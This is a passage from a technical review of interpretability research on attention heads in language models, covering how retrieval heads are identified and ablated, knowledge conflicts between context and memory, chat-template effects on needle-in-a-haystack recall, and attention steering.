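The fraction adjusts for the difference in length between the needle and the rest of the text. In the worked example, a needle of 12 tokens in a text of 3,000 contributes 4.7 to the correct token's score. The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, or 0.23 for every 12 tokens. Subtracting 0.23 from 4.7 gives a contrast of about 4.5. A head that adds a little to the answer's score from every part of the text has a contrast close to zero.

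The third step averages the contrast over all correct answer tokens in the tests the model passed. Each token counts equally, and scores can be negative.

LOCOS would reduce to a comparison of attention weights if a head contributed the same amount per unit of attention from every position. Gema and colleagues present literal copying as the case where this holds. But a copying head writes whatever token it attends to, so it raises the answer's score only from positions that contain the answer. They also assume this when they derive the copy score. Attention works well in literal needle tests because the answer occurs in the needle and hardly anywhere else.

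LOCOS measures only a head's direct effect on the output. Later heads can amplify or cancel that head's contribution, and a feed-forward layer may turn an apparently irrelevant vector into one that supports the answer. A head that contributes indirectly like this gets a low score.

### Removing the heads that LOCOS selects

Gema and colleagues chose heads on NoLiMa, a needle test in which the question and answer may share no words with the relevant part of the needle. They then ablated those heads on 800 other NoLiMa tests, with the average-query method described earlier. The score is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the correct answer appears in the output in the right order. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with no heads ablated.

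| How the ablated heads were chosen | 5 heads ablated | 50 heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Copy score on standard needle tests | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Copy score on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402, regardless of how many were removed. In four of the other five models, removing 50 LOCOS heads also brought the score close to zero, and in Qwen3-32B it fell to 0.077.

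The comparison puts the copy score at a disadvantage because, on NoLiMa, the token a head attends to is rarely the token the model produces. The best head's copy score was only 0.03, compared with 0.97 on standard needle tests. Copy scores from standard tests are more meaningful, but they select heads for a different task. These results show that copying is a poor criterion for selecting heads when the answer isn't a literal quotation, but they don't show that attention is a poor criterion.

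Gema and colleagues made a version of LOCOS that differs only in using attention weights instead of logit contributions. The table gives the scores they report for three models.

| Model | Heads ablated | LOCOS | Attention-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 0.077 | 0.346 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

Ablating the heads selected by LOCOS also did more damage in Gemma-3-12B, and the two versions were about equal in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In Gemma-3-27B, ablating the heads selected by the attention-only version did more damage at both 20 and 50 heads. Gema and colleagues tried to explain this exception by adding a learned correction for what later layers do to a head's output. The correction closed much of the gap at 50 heads but worsened the choice of the first few heads, so the exception remains unexplained.

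Attention is therefore quite a good guide to which heads matter. On Qwen3-8B, the attention-only version brought the score down to 0.148, about halfway between 0.292 for the copy score and zero for LOCOS. This improvement over the copy score came from dropping the copying requirement and choosing heads on the right kind of test, without measuring what the heads write.

But this success depends on knowing where the needle is, so it doesn't carry over to the user-token rule. In the earlier four-head example, the attention-only version would rank head C, which attends mostly to the needle, far above head D, which the user-token rule picks. QRScore and CoRe also use labelled passages and might do about as well as the attention-only version, but Gema and colleagues didn't include them.

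### Is the result circular?

LOCOS selects heads that raise the score of the correct token, so removing them might lower that score whether or not they retrieve anything. To test this possibility, Gema and colleagues ablated the heads with the most negative LOCOS scores, which they describe as contributing heavily to the correct answer, but mainly from text outside the needle. Removing up to 50 of these heads had no more effect than removing random heads.

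That is only a partial answer, because a head can also get a negative score by lowering the correct token's score from inside the needle. The bottom 50 may therefore include heads that make the right answer less likely, and removing these heads could offset the loss of heads that make it more likely.

The results on the factual questions and sums mentioned earlier, which need no retrieval, are more convincing. A model must write a correct answer in these tasks too, so removing general-purpose output heads should have lowered its accuracy, but accuracy stayed close to normal. Gema and colleagues also subtracted the proportional loss on these tasks from the proportional loss on NoLiMa, so a model that lost all its retrieval ability and nothing else would score 1. LOCOS reached the highest maximum score in all six models.

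The heads also matter beyond the kind of test used to find them. Ablating the top 50 in Qwen3-8B reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. BABILong includes stories in which people carry a football from room to room, and the model has to say where the football is. Copying alone can't solve this, because the story mentions many rooms.

However, LOCOS heads were the most important group in only six of the twelve comparisons across six models and these two tasks. On MuSiQue, both Gemma models and OLMo-3.1-32B lost more accuracy without their copy-score heads than without their LOCOS heads. On BABILong, removing the copy-score heads slightly improved three models, while removing the LOCOS heads harmed all six. Gema and colleagues suggest that questions like those in MuSiQue need both literal copying and other forms of retrieval. A head's importance evidently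 depends on the task, even when researchers measure what the head writes.

Attributing an answer to one head on LOCOS's list is also risky. To test each head, Gema and colleagues ran a model on a prompt without a usable needle, inserted that head's output from a run with the needle intact, and measured how far this moved the model towards the correct answer. The ten most effective heads included only two of LOCOS's top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues therefore treat the LOCOS heads as performing retrieval jointly, and don't claim that each one is essential.

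### Reading the question and retrieving the answer

A head that attends to the user's turn may help the model identify its task. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) separates this role from retrieval in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Its method works backwards through the network from the answer's logit, dividing the logit among the components that contributed to it.

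They first compared how much each head contributed when the model answered from a document altered to contradict its memory and when it answered correctly with no document. They used the name "in-context heads" for the 100 heads whose contribution was most tied to the document, and "parametric heads" for the 100 at the opposite end, because a model's parameters store what it has learned.

Removing 20 in-context heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reduced its ability to answer from documents about as much as removing 100 heads chosen by Wu and colleagues' attention-based method. The in-context heads had been selected on one dataset but were also important on another. Removing parametric heads mainly affected answers to questions asked without a document. When a question came with an altered document, removing these heads made the model slightly more likely to give the document's answer.

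Unexpectedly, removing the in-context heads also harmed performance when there was no document to retrieve from. Kahardipraja and colleagues suspected that some of these heads process the question. They traced how much of each head's contribution came from attending to the question and how much from attending to the answer in the document. They call the heads that rank highest for the question task heads and those that rank highest for the answer retrieval heads. The question's contribution peaked in the middle layers and the answer's in later ones.

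To check the roles of the task heads, researchers recorded these heads' outputs while the model read a question, such as where a person was born. They then inserted those outputs while the model read another person's biography with no question attached. If task heads represent the question, the model should answer it for the second person.

To test retrieval heads, Kahardipraja and colleagues hid the title of a famous poem in a biography and again included no question. They increased these heads' attention to the title and checked whether the model copied it. The table gives recall, the percentage of the expected words that appear in the output.

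| Model | Task heads' outputs inserted | Random heads' outputs inserted | Retrieval heads' attention increased | Random heads' attention increased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.75 | 18.00 | 93.45 | 15.94 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 88.50 | 9.50 | 97.03 | 8.56 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 88.00 | 7.50 | 87.36 | 3.89 |

The poem experiment tests whether attending to a passage is enough for a head to supply the answer. Increasing random heads' attention to the title seldom made the model copy it, so attention alone is not enough. Extra attention leads to copying only in heads whose value vectors and output matrices are suited to it. In those heads, attention has a large effect on the output, unlike in most of Jain and Wallace's experiments. Because the researchers forced the heads to attend to the title, the results show what the heads can do, but not how often they do it in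 ordinary use.

A similar experiment supported the role of the parametric heads, though less strongly. Kahardipraja and colleagues recorded the heads' outputs for a statement about one person and inserted them into a question about somebody else. The first person's details then appeared in the answer an average of 30 percentage points more often than with random heads.

Task heads are a particular problem for the user-token rule, because a head that attends almost entirely to the question can score highest in its layer. Ablating such a head might ruin the answer even though the head carried nothing from the document, so an ablation can show that a context retrieval head matters without showing that it retrieves. Repeating the ablation on questions that need no document would help distinguish the two roles, since removing a task head should hurt performance there too.

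Once a researcher knows which heads write the answer, the attention of those heads is a good guide to the answer's source. Kahardipraja and colleagues measured how strongly each retrieval head wrote the first answer token, then trained a simple classifier on these measurements to predict whether the token came from the document or from memory. The classifier's area under the ROC curve was between 0.94 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

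The heads' attention weights were then combined, with more influence given to heads that wrote the answer strongly. The position with the most combined attention was the source of the answer in 97% of cases for Llama, 96% for Mistral and 84% for Gemma. The classifier was trained on altered documents that contradict the model's memory, so it may do less well in the more common situation where the two agree.

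### When the document contradicts the model's memory

When a document conflicts with the model's memory, it is easier to see which of them a head's output supports. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts that, for example, stated that the capital of France is Rome and then asked for the capital of France. They used only questions that the model could answer correctly from memory, so the answer "Rome" indicates that the model followed the context, while "Paris" indicates that it relied on what it had learned in training.

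One experiment on GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1,200 heads, blocked attention from the last position to different parts of the prompt and measured how the probability of the answer changed. When the model answered "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" in the middle and later layers made that answer more likely, while blocking attention to "France" in the supplied statement made it less likely.

Jin and colleagues infer that the last position gets the remembered capital partly from the word "France" in the context. Their other experiments suggest that this happens because early feed-forward layers add stored information about France to the position of that word, and later attention heads move it to the end of the prompt.

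This is a counterexample to treating attention mass on the context as use of the context. A head that attends to "France" in the supplied statement and a head that attends to "Rome" both add to the total on user tokens, but the "France" head retrieves a fact from the model's training that contradicts the statement.

A model can also give the same answer by copying it from the context or by recalling stored information. When Jin and colleagues supplied one statement naming the correct capital and one naming a false capital, GPT-2 XL gave the answer that matched its memory 97.6% of the time. Blocking attention indicated that the model copied "Paris" from the correct statement and no longer relied on the information stored at "France".

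Jin and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible by changing one head's output at a time and measuring the effect on the two candidate answers. They found memory heads, which favour the answer from training, and context heads, which favour the answer in the prompt. Both types are mostly in the middle and later layers. The researchers then disabled selected heads by setting their outputs to zero. In Llama-2-7B, disabling heads that opposed the answer from training raised that answer's share from 46.3% to 98.1%. Disabling heads that opposed the answer in the prompt raised its share from 53.7% to 97.4%.

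Heads chosen on questions about capitals also affected questions about other facts, though sometimes much less. In GPT-2 XL, for example, disabling these heads raised the share of remembered capitals from 59.2% to 97.9%, but on a dataset about countries the share rose only from 37.2% to 50.9%. Jin and colleagues regard the heads as general memory and context heads, but acknowledge that their task is simple and that the heads may have other functions.

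Later work casts doubt on such fixed roles. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that a component can contribute to both the remembered answer and the context's answer. In its review of this research, *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that context heads and memory heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and that the combined effect of several interventions isn't always the sum of their separate effects. Labelling a head from one type of prompt is therefore risky, especially if the label is based on attention alone.

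Whether a model follows the context also depends on how well it knows the fact. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) studied cases where both the context and the model's own knowledge could influence the answer. Each unit increase in the logarithm of a subject's popularity reduced the odds of following the context by 31% to 40%. In a Llama model, the share of answers that followed the context was 0.846 for the facts it knew least well and 0.538 for those it knew best. Even if a head retrieves the document's answer equally well in both cases, the model's own answer competes more strongly with it when the model knows the fact well.

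Models that read images show a similar division. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found that a small group of heads in the upper layers resolves conflicts between a picture and common knowledge. Attention tended to push the answer towards the picture, and the feed-forward layers pushed it towards what the model had learned. But individual heads may not control the choice between sources. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) found that in models fine-tuned to choose between context and memory, a single direction in one layer's vectors controlled how far they relied on the context.

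### What can attention mass on user tokens establish?

Low attention mass can rule out a large direct contribution. If $U$ is the set of user tokens and $m_U$ is a head's attention mass on them, the amount that the head directly adds to the answer's score from those tokens has an upper limit:

$$\left|\sum_{j \in U} \phi_{t,j}\right| \le m_U \cdot \max_{j \in U} \left|u_y^{\top} W_O v_j\right|$$

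If a head can change the answer's score by at most 16 per unit of attention, as in the "Yuki" example, an attention mass of 0.01 on user tokens can change it by at most 0.16. The head could still pass on information from the document indirectly, because an earlier head may have moved that information to a role marker or the opening words of the answer, which don't count as user tokens.

High attention mass does not guarantee a minimum effect on the answer's score. A head that puts 0.85 of its attention on user tokens may raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged, and any change may come from the question or from remembered facts.

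Attention mass is more informative when a researcher compares the same head on the same text under two conditions. If the head's total attention to user tokens halves, its direct contribution from them also halves, provided that the proportions of attention among those tokens and what the head writes from each one stay the same. A change to the prompt can alter both, so the researcher needs to check them in each comparison.

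Neither Gema and colleagues nor Kahardipraja and colleagues tested heads chosen by their attention to user tokens. The most useful missing experiment would be to measure these heads' logit contributions on prompts with known answers, then compare the effect of ablating them with that of ablating random heads from the same layers. If ablating the chosen heads lowered accuracy on questions about a document but not on questions that can be answered without one, that would be good evidence that this selection method finds heads that retrieve.

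## What changes when a chat template marks the user's text?

In 2024, Wang and colleagues gave chat models the same needle tests with and without the chat template. With the template, the models' answers included less of the needle, and one head, measured in some of the models, gave less attention to the user's text. The researchers concluded that instruction fine-tuning leaves the ability to retrieve intact, but that the template inhibits it by drawing attention away from the user's text.

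### The needle results

The first version of the paper covers four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, along with their base models. The 400 needle tests for each model used contexts from 200 tokens up to the model's maximum. Wang and colleagues tested the base model on plain text, the chat model on the same plain text, and the chat model with its official template, each time ending the prompt with the opening words of the answer. They also tested the chat models with the template but without those words. The table shows average keyword recall in percent.

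| Model | Maximum context | Base, plain text | Chat, plain text | Chat, template | Chat, template, no opening words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 98.67 | 99.75 | 97.75 | 82.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8,192 | 99.50 | 100 | 95.25 | 95.35 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 32,768 | 100 | 99.00 | 94.14 | 93.92 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 32,768 | 100 | 99.32 | 84.71 | 72.00 |

On plain text, the chat models did about as well as their base models, so fine-tuning had not removed their ability to find the needle. Adding the template lowered recall most in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, from 99.32% to 84.71%, which is equivalent to completely failing 58 more of the 400 tests. Llama-2-7B-Chat lost the equivalent of only eight tests.

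The two Mistral models have the same number of parameters and the same maximum context, and both base models scored 100%. Yet the template lowered one model's recall three times as much as the other's. The difference probably comes from how the developers fine-tuned them.

Wang and colleagues argue that the loss affects short texts as well as long ones, but their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct suggest that this model loses recall almost only on long ones. In a separate test with contexts of at most 4,096 tokens, it scored 100% with the template and without the opening words. Its 95.35% in the table comes from contexts of up to 8,192 tokens, so nearly all the loss must have been in the longer half, where recall would have averaged about 91%.

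### Does the template block retrieval or change the task?

Without a chat template, the model continues a single text made up of the context, the question and the opening words of the answer, which end in "is". If those opening words repeat the needle's wording, an induction head can find the earlier match and copy what followed it. A template puts role markers between the user's text and the opening words, which could make this kind of copying harder.

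*Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) measures how much of their training text models can recite. It left templates out of its main experiments because of this boundary. When it put the start of a passage in the user's turn and scored the continuation as the assistant's reply, measured memorisation fell substantially in every model. Less attention to the user's text could explain that result, but so could the change of task, because chat models are fine-tuned to reply to a passage instead of continuing it.

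A chat template can also lower accuracy when there is no long document to search. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 maths questions with and without a template, keeping the content of the prompt the same. The template lowered accuracy in all six, including Qwen3-8B (2025). A drop in needle recall might therefore be part of a more general effect of formatting.

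The limit on answer length matters too. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) tested models on questions with varying numbers of irrelevant documents in the prompt. With a template, Llama 2 answered 9.10% of questions correctly with no irrelevant documents and 22.87% with 14. The output limit cut off 53.6% of its wrong answers with no irrelevant documents and 68.8% with 14. With a template and a higher limit, Llama 3 scored 77.74% with no irrelevant documents and 80.77% with 14, and its results were far more stable than with the template alone.

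Wang and colleagues limited needle answers to 50 tokens. That limit should rarely matter when the prompt supplies the opening words, because the model can go straight to the answer. Without those words, a chat model may use many of the 50 tokens on an introduction, which could account for some of the fall from 97.75% to 82.71% in Llama-2-7B-Chat. It isn't clear how much, and the table has no result for plain text without the opening words for comparison.

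The most important untested combination is a base model with the template. A base model has had little or no training on the markers, so any loss of recall would come from inserting unfamiliar tokens into the prompt. If the chat model lost much more recall than the base model, that would be good evidence of a bias learned in fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues suggest that this bias comes from the training conversations. If few of them require exact retrieval, the model may learn to attend less to text marked as the user's. Their fine-tuning results fit this idea. They trained Llama-2-7B separately on two sets of conversations, ShareGPT and UltraChat, using the same template. In needle tests of up to 4,000 tokens without the opening words, recall was 33.8% for the ShareGPT model and 98.5% for the UltraChat model. So with suitable training data, a template need not reduce recall much.

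*Context-Parametric Inversion* also attributes a loss of context use to training data. It found that instruction fine-tuning can make Llama, Mistral and Pythia models rely less on supplied text even while their scores on standard benchmarks keep rising. The paper traces this to training examples in which the context agrees with facts the model has already learned, since these do little to train it to use the context. This explanation doesn't depend on a template, though a template could still trigger the learned behaviour.

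The needle results come from models released in 2023 and 2024. No one seems to have published a rerun of the comparison on chat models from 2025 or 2026.

### How the attention plot is made

Wang and colleagues examined the context retrieval head in layer 15 of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct just before the first keyword of the answer. They measured how much of its attention went to the user's tokens, the assistant's opening words, the beginning-of-sequence token and the template's markers.

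With the template, attention moved from user tokens to assistant tokens, on average across needle tests with contexts of 200 to 4,000 tokens. So that prompts with and without markers could be compared, the markers' share of attention was left out and the other three shares were rescaled to add up to 1. Before rescaling, the markers also took a large part of the attention.

This shift occurs in Llama-3-8B-Instruct even though the model had perfect recall of the needle with the template on contexts up to 4,096 tokens, which covers every length in the plot. The conditions differ slightly, because the perfect score came from prompts without the opening words. Still, the model can evidently find the answer even when a head gives the user's text a smaller share of its attention.

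The plot groups all user tokens together, although the needle's position is known. Separating the needle from the rest would show whether attention dropped for the answer or only for irrelevant text. The share of attention on the assistant's tokens is also ambiguous, because the positions of its opening words may already hold information from the needle.

### How much of the fall comes from selection?

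As the earlier example with two heads showed, a head chosen for its high attention without the template can show lower attention with it, even if the template has no effect on average. Layer 15 of each model has 32 heads to choose from, so this selection effect could be much larger.

A simple calculation, using assumed values instead of measurements from the paper, shows how large. Suppose the heads' masses on user tokens follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10, both with and without the template. The highest of 32 such values is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.61. If $r$ is the correlation between the heads' masses in the two conditions, the expected fall for the winning head is

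$$(1 - r) \times 2.07 \times 0.10$$

| Correlation between conditions | Winner without template | Same head with template | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

Selecting the right heads therefore matters a great deal if the template changes how the heads rank, but hardly at all if the same heads still rank highest. The correlation would be easy to calculate from the attention weights of all 32 heads.

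Averaging over 400 tests doesn't remove the effect if the head is chosen before the averaging. The first version of the paper names one head per model, head 14 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and head 30 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while a later appendix describes choosing a head separately for each prompt. A fixed head is less affected by chance differences between prompts, but it might still have been chosen because it happens to respond unusually well to plain text.

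A better control would choose the head using half of the prompts, based on its average mass across both conditions, and measure it on the other half. Neither condition would have an advantage, so any remaining fall would have to come from the template.

*Weight Patching* (2026) compared heads that matter for following instructions with two controls that would also be useful here, the same heads in the base model and random heads in the tuned model. The selected heads gave far more attention per token to the instructions than to other text, while both controls spread their attention almost evenly. The paper selected the heads by its own patching method and not by their attention, so the result didn't follow from how it chose them.

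### What rescaling hides

In a softmax, the ratio between two tokens' weights depends only on their own query-key products. Leaving out the markers and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one therefore gives exactly the weights the head would have had if the markers had been masked, with every query and key unchanged. This corrects for the attention weight the markers take from other tokens, but not for changes the markers cause in earlier layers.

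It can also hide a real loss. The next table gives three invented distributions of attention for one head.

| Case | First token | Markers | Opening words | User tokens | User share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No template | 0.50 | – | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Markers take 30% from every group | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Markers replace part of the sink | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

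When the markers take the same proportion of attention from every group, the head attends less to the user's text, but the rescaled share stays the same. If they instead take over part of the first token's role as an attention sink, attention to the user's text doesn't change and the rescaled share rises. Rescaling works against the result that Wang and colleagues reported in both cases, so their finding is stronger because it holds after rescaling. The original attention masses still better indicate how much the head can contribute to the answer.

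They left out the markers partly because such tokens have little meaning of their own. But such a token can still store information from other positions. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found this in models that generate images from written prompts. For the prompt "An apple", the model Qwen-Image received two content tokens and five template tokens. Average attention from the image was 0.020 to the content tokens and 0.23 to the template tokens, and the paper's interventions indicate that the template tokens carried the prompt's meaning.

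A chat model could use its markers in a similar way, but only those after the user's text, because tokens can't attend to later positions. Some of the attention removed from the plot may therefore have gone to information from the user's document.

### Looking at every head

The plot covers only layer 15, so it can't show whether heads in other layers make up for the loss. A heatmap of every head in every layer would show this. *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (2025) drew such maps for LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads images and text, to show which heads attend strongly to visual tokens, ordinary text or the system prompt. It labelled heads by whether their attention passed a threshold, so a layer could have several heads of one type or none.

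Each cell in one map could show how much the template changes a head's attention to user tokens, and a second map could show the change for the needle alone. If the losses in layer 15 came with gains in layers 17 and 20, the model might retrieve as well as before. Anyone who picked out the cells with the largest changes would need to check them on new prompts, because choosing extreme values from 1,024 heads brings back the selection effect.

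A heatmap reduces each head to one number. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive tool from the AI company Anthropic for finding out what a head does across many kinds of text. It starts with a scatter plot in which each point is a head and the axes can be any measured quantity. A researcher can then open texts on which a head is especially active and see where each token attends. The tool can also break down an attention score or a head's output into features, which are learned patterns such as "the current token is a newline".

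One head in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku illustrates why this is useful. Earlier work had found that it attends from one newline to the previous one to help calculate line width. In HeadVis, Luger and colleagues saw that it also connects the pieces of long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and the pieces of years, attending from "776" to "1" in "1776". Its query, key and output vectors formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. Browsing examples had not revealed exactly which years trigger this attention, but when the researchers tried different years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

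If head 14 in Llama-2-7B-Chat also has several behaviours, its average attention to user tokens combines them all, and the template might change that average by weakening a behaviour unrelated to retrieval. Needle prompts cover only a narrow sample of what a head does, and Luger and colleagues found that a head's behaviour on varied text rarely matches what one would infer from a narrow task.

They studied another head that earlier work had linked to choosing answers in multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated it most strongly contained such a question. The head seemed to find and copy content that the model had identified as relevant and was about to repeat. This is roughly what a general retrieval head would do, but they checked only a handful of examples and aren't fully convinced that the head has a single function.

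HeadVis also produced a clear case of a head attending to a word because of information copied there from elsewhere. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head put a weight of 0.87 on the word "a" at "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. Sorting tokens into user, assistant and template groups misses this transfer because the group shows who wrote a token, not where the information at its position came from.

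A useful first step would be to plot each head's attention to user tokens without the template against its attention with it. Heads that attend equally in both cases would lie on the diagonal, and a researcher could inspect the heads furthest from it to see which tokens they no longer attend to. The public release of HeadVis has no option for typing in new text, so the researcher would have to prepare both sets of prompts in advance. Luger and colleagues say that heads that often attend over long distances have been studied less, and they would like to see HeadVis used on long contexts.

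Even a complete description of one head might cover only part of the retrieval process. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for an attention layer that represents the layer's computation as a set of features, each able to draw on several heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. Their results, which they present as preliminary, suggest that attention functions are often spread across heads. If retrieval is spread this way, the template could weaken it through small changes in many heads, and the winning head in layer 15 might show little of the effect.

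### Does lost attention cause the lost recall?

The template lowers both recall and attention to user tokens, but one need not cause the other. The markers change the vectors passing through every layer, which can affect the feed-forward layers and what each head writes, as well as where it attends. Wang and colleagues wrote in their 2024 abstract that the decline was "partially caused" by the template's bias, but in the abstract of the NeurIPS version they described it as "associated with" a bias toward different roles.

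The existing tests could provide somewhat better evidence. If reduced attention causes the failures, the model should attend less to the needle in prompts where it fails than in prompts of the same length and needle depth where it succeeds. The first version's plots leave out Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which has the largest loss and therefore the most failures to compare. Even if the difference were clear, low attention and failure could share a cause, such as a poor match between the query and the needle that affects many heads at once. A direct test has to keep the template in place, raise the attention to the user's text, and measure whether recall recovers.

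## Does steering these heads improve retrieval?

Wang and colleagues tested this on two Llama-2 chat models. They kept the template and increased the attention from each layer's context retrieval head to the user's text. This recovered part of the lost needle recall, but the gain was small, and they didn't try other heads for comparison. Later methods that emphasise selected parts of the text, or scale each head's output, have produced much larger gains.

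### How attention steering works

Attention steering changes attention weights while a model runs so that chosen tokens receive more attention. Wang and colleagues took their procedure from PASTA, introduced in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023, a different group from the one that introduced QRScore). PASTA is designed to let a user emphasise part of a prompt, much as a writer uses bold type, without changing the model's learned weights.

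Let $G$ be the set of favoured tokens and $m_G$ a head's attention mass on them. PASTA multiplies the weight on every other token by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 (α in the paper), then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1:

$$\alpha'_{t,j} = \begin{cases} \alpha_{t,j}/Z & \text{if } j \in G \\ \lambda\,\alpha_{t,j}/Z & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad Z = m_G + \lambda\,(1 - m_G)$$

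The favoured tokens' new mass is $m_G/Z$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a mass of 0.50 becomes 0.50/0.55, or 0.91. Adding $\log \lambda$ (here, −2.3) to the scaled query-key product of every other token before the softmax gives the same result.

The favoured weights are all divided by the same $Z$, so their proportions stay the same. Zhang and colleagues chose multiplication because adding a large constant to each favoured weight would make the weights nearly equal and lose information. They set $\lambda$ to 0.01 and found that the exact value mattered little, but they warn against zero, which removes the rest of the prompt from the steered heads.

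### Choosing heads by their effect

Zhang and colleagues selected heads by performance rather than attention mass. They steered one head at a time, measured performance on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks, and kept the heads that ranked near the top on all four. In LLaMA-7B, 86 of the 1,024 heads were in the top 500 on every task, compared with about 58 expected if the four rankings were unrelated. With a cut-off of 300, the numbers are 25 and about 8, so some heads seem to be useful to steer across tasks.

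Two of the tasks resemble retrieval. In one, the model names a person's occupation from a biography whose first sentence is emphasised. In the other, the prompt gives an outdated fact and its replacement, and the replacement is emphasised. A third task asks for an answer in JSON, with that instruction emphasised. The table gives percentages, including results for heads chosen without using the task being tested.

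| Model | Heads chosen on | Correct occupation | New fact preferred | Valid JSON | Correct answer in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | No steering | 87.36 | 58.50 | 60.00 | 54.94 |
| LLaMA-7B | The other three tasks | 93.54 | 98.82 | 88.16 | 49.08 |
| LLaMA-7B | All four tasks | 95.28 | 99.60 | 96.64 | 85.09 |
| GPT-J | No steering | 72.76 | 42.14 | 28.83 | 25.09 |
| GPT-J | The other three tasks | 80.84 | 99.54 | 46.68 | 34.71 |
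| GPT-J | All four tasks | 94.96 | 98.62 | 91.50 | 18.63 |

Steering helped both models use the emphasised fact, even when the heads came from other tasks. The JSON results are less encouraging. In the last row, GPT-J produced valid JSON more than three times as often with steering, but gave the correct answer less often. A model can follow the emphasised instruction yet fail to use the biography correctly.

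The choice of heads also made a large difference. Steering every head of LLaMA-7B on the JSON task gave worse results than steering none, and Zhang and colleagues recommend steering between 50 and 150.

### What happens when all user text is favoured?

Wang and colleagues used PASTA's formula but favoured the user's whole turn instead of a marked passage, and steered the context retrieval head in each layer instead of heads selected by their effect. The table applies their method to the earlier four-head example, with $\lambda = 0.1$.

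| Head | User tokens before | User tokens after | Needle before | Needle after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.023 |

A smaller $\lambda$ would not help head D, which the user-token rule picks. Even if all of D's attention went to user tokens, the needle's share would be 0.02/0.85, or about 0.0235, because steering cannot change how D divides that attention between the needle and the irrelevant text around it.

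A more general problem is that the rule chooses the head in each layer whose attention to the user's text this kind of steering can increase the least. Steering can multiply the weight on any user token by at most $1/m_U$, where $m_U$ is the head's mass on user tokens before steering, and the rule chooses the head with the largest $m_U$. The limit is 1.18 for D, 1.54 for C and 10 for A.

In some layers the highest mass may be low, and steering then has a large effect that may not be useful. Steering would raise a head with 0.15 of its attention on user tokens and the rest on the first token to 0.64 on user tokens. If the head was using the first token as an attention sink because it had nothing to retrieve, it would now write something into the residual stream anyway. The earlier experiment on sinks in Mistral-7B suggests this can be worse than switching the head off.

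### The test on two Llama-2 models

Wang and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat on needle tests and on two reading-comprehension datasets, QuAC and DROP. QuAC contains open-ended questions that a model can answer with a piece of the passage. DROP questions also require operations such as adding, sorting or counting. Scores on both datasets are the percentage of responses that contain the correct answer.

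| Test | Model | Template | Template with steering | No template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle recall | 7B | 99.17 | 99.35 | 99.75 |
| Needle recall | 13B | 92.07 | 93.75 | 95.78 |
| QuAC | 7B | 22.20 | 22.20 | – |
| QuAC | 13B | 18.60 | 19.00 | – |
| DROP | 7B | 44.22 | 44.16 | – |
| DROP | 13B | 46.20 | 45.84 | – |

Steering closed about 31% of the gap between the template and no-template scores in the 7B model and about 45% in the 13B model, but the absolute gains were small. Over 400 tests, the 7B model's gain of 0.18 percentage points equals less than one complete needle, and the 13B model's gain of 1.68 points equals about seven.

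The 7B model's gain from steering is too small to interpret. When Wang and colleagues reworded the needle prompt in four ways, the model's recall with the template had a standard deviation of 0.28 points, which is larger than that gain. Their full results also list its average recall without the template as 99.40%, not 99.75%. On that figure, steering would have closed 78% of the gap, but only because the gap was so small. The 13B model's gain is more convincing because it is over twice that model's standard deviation of 0.76 points.

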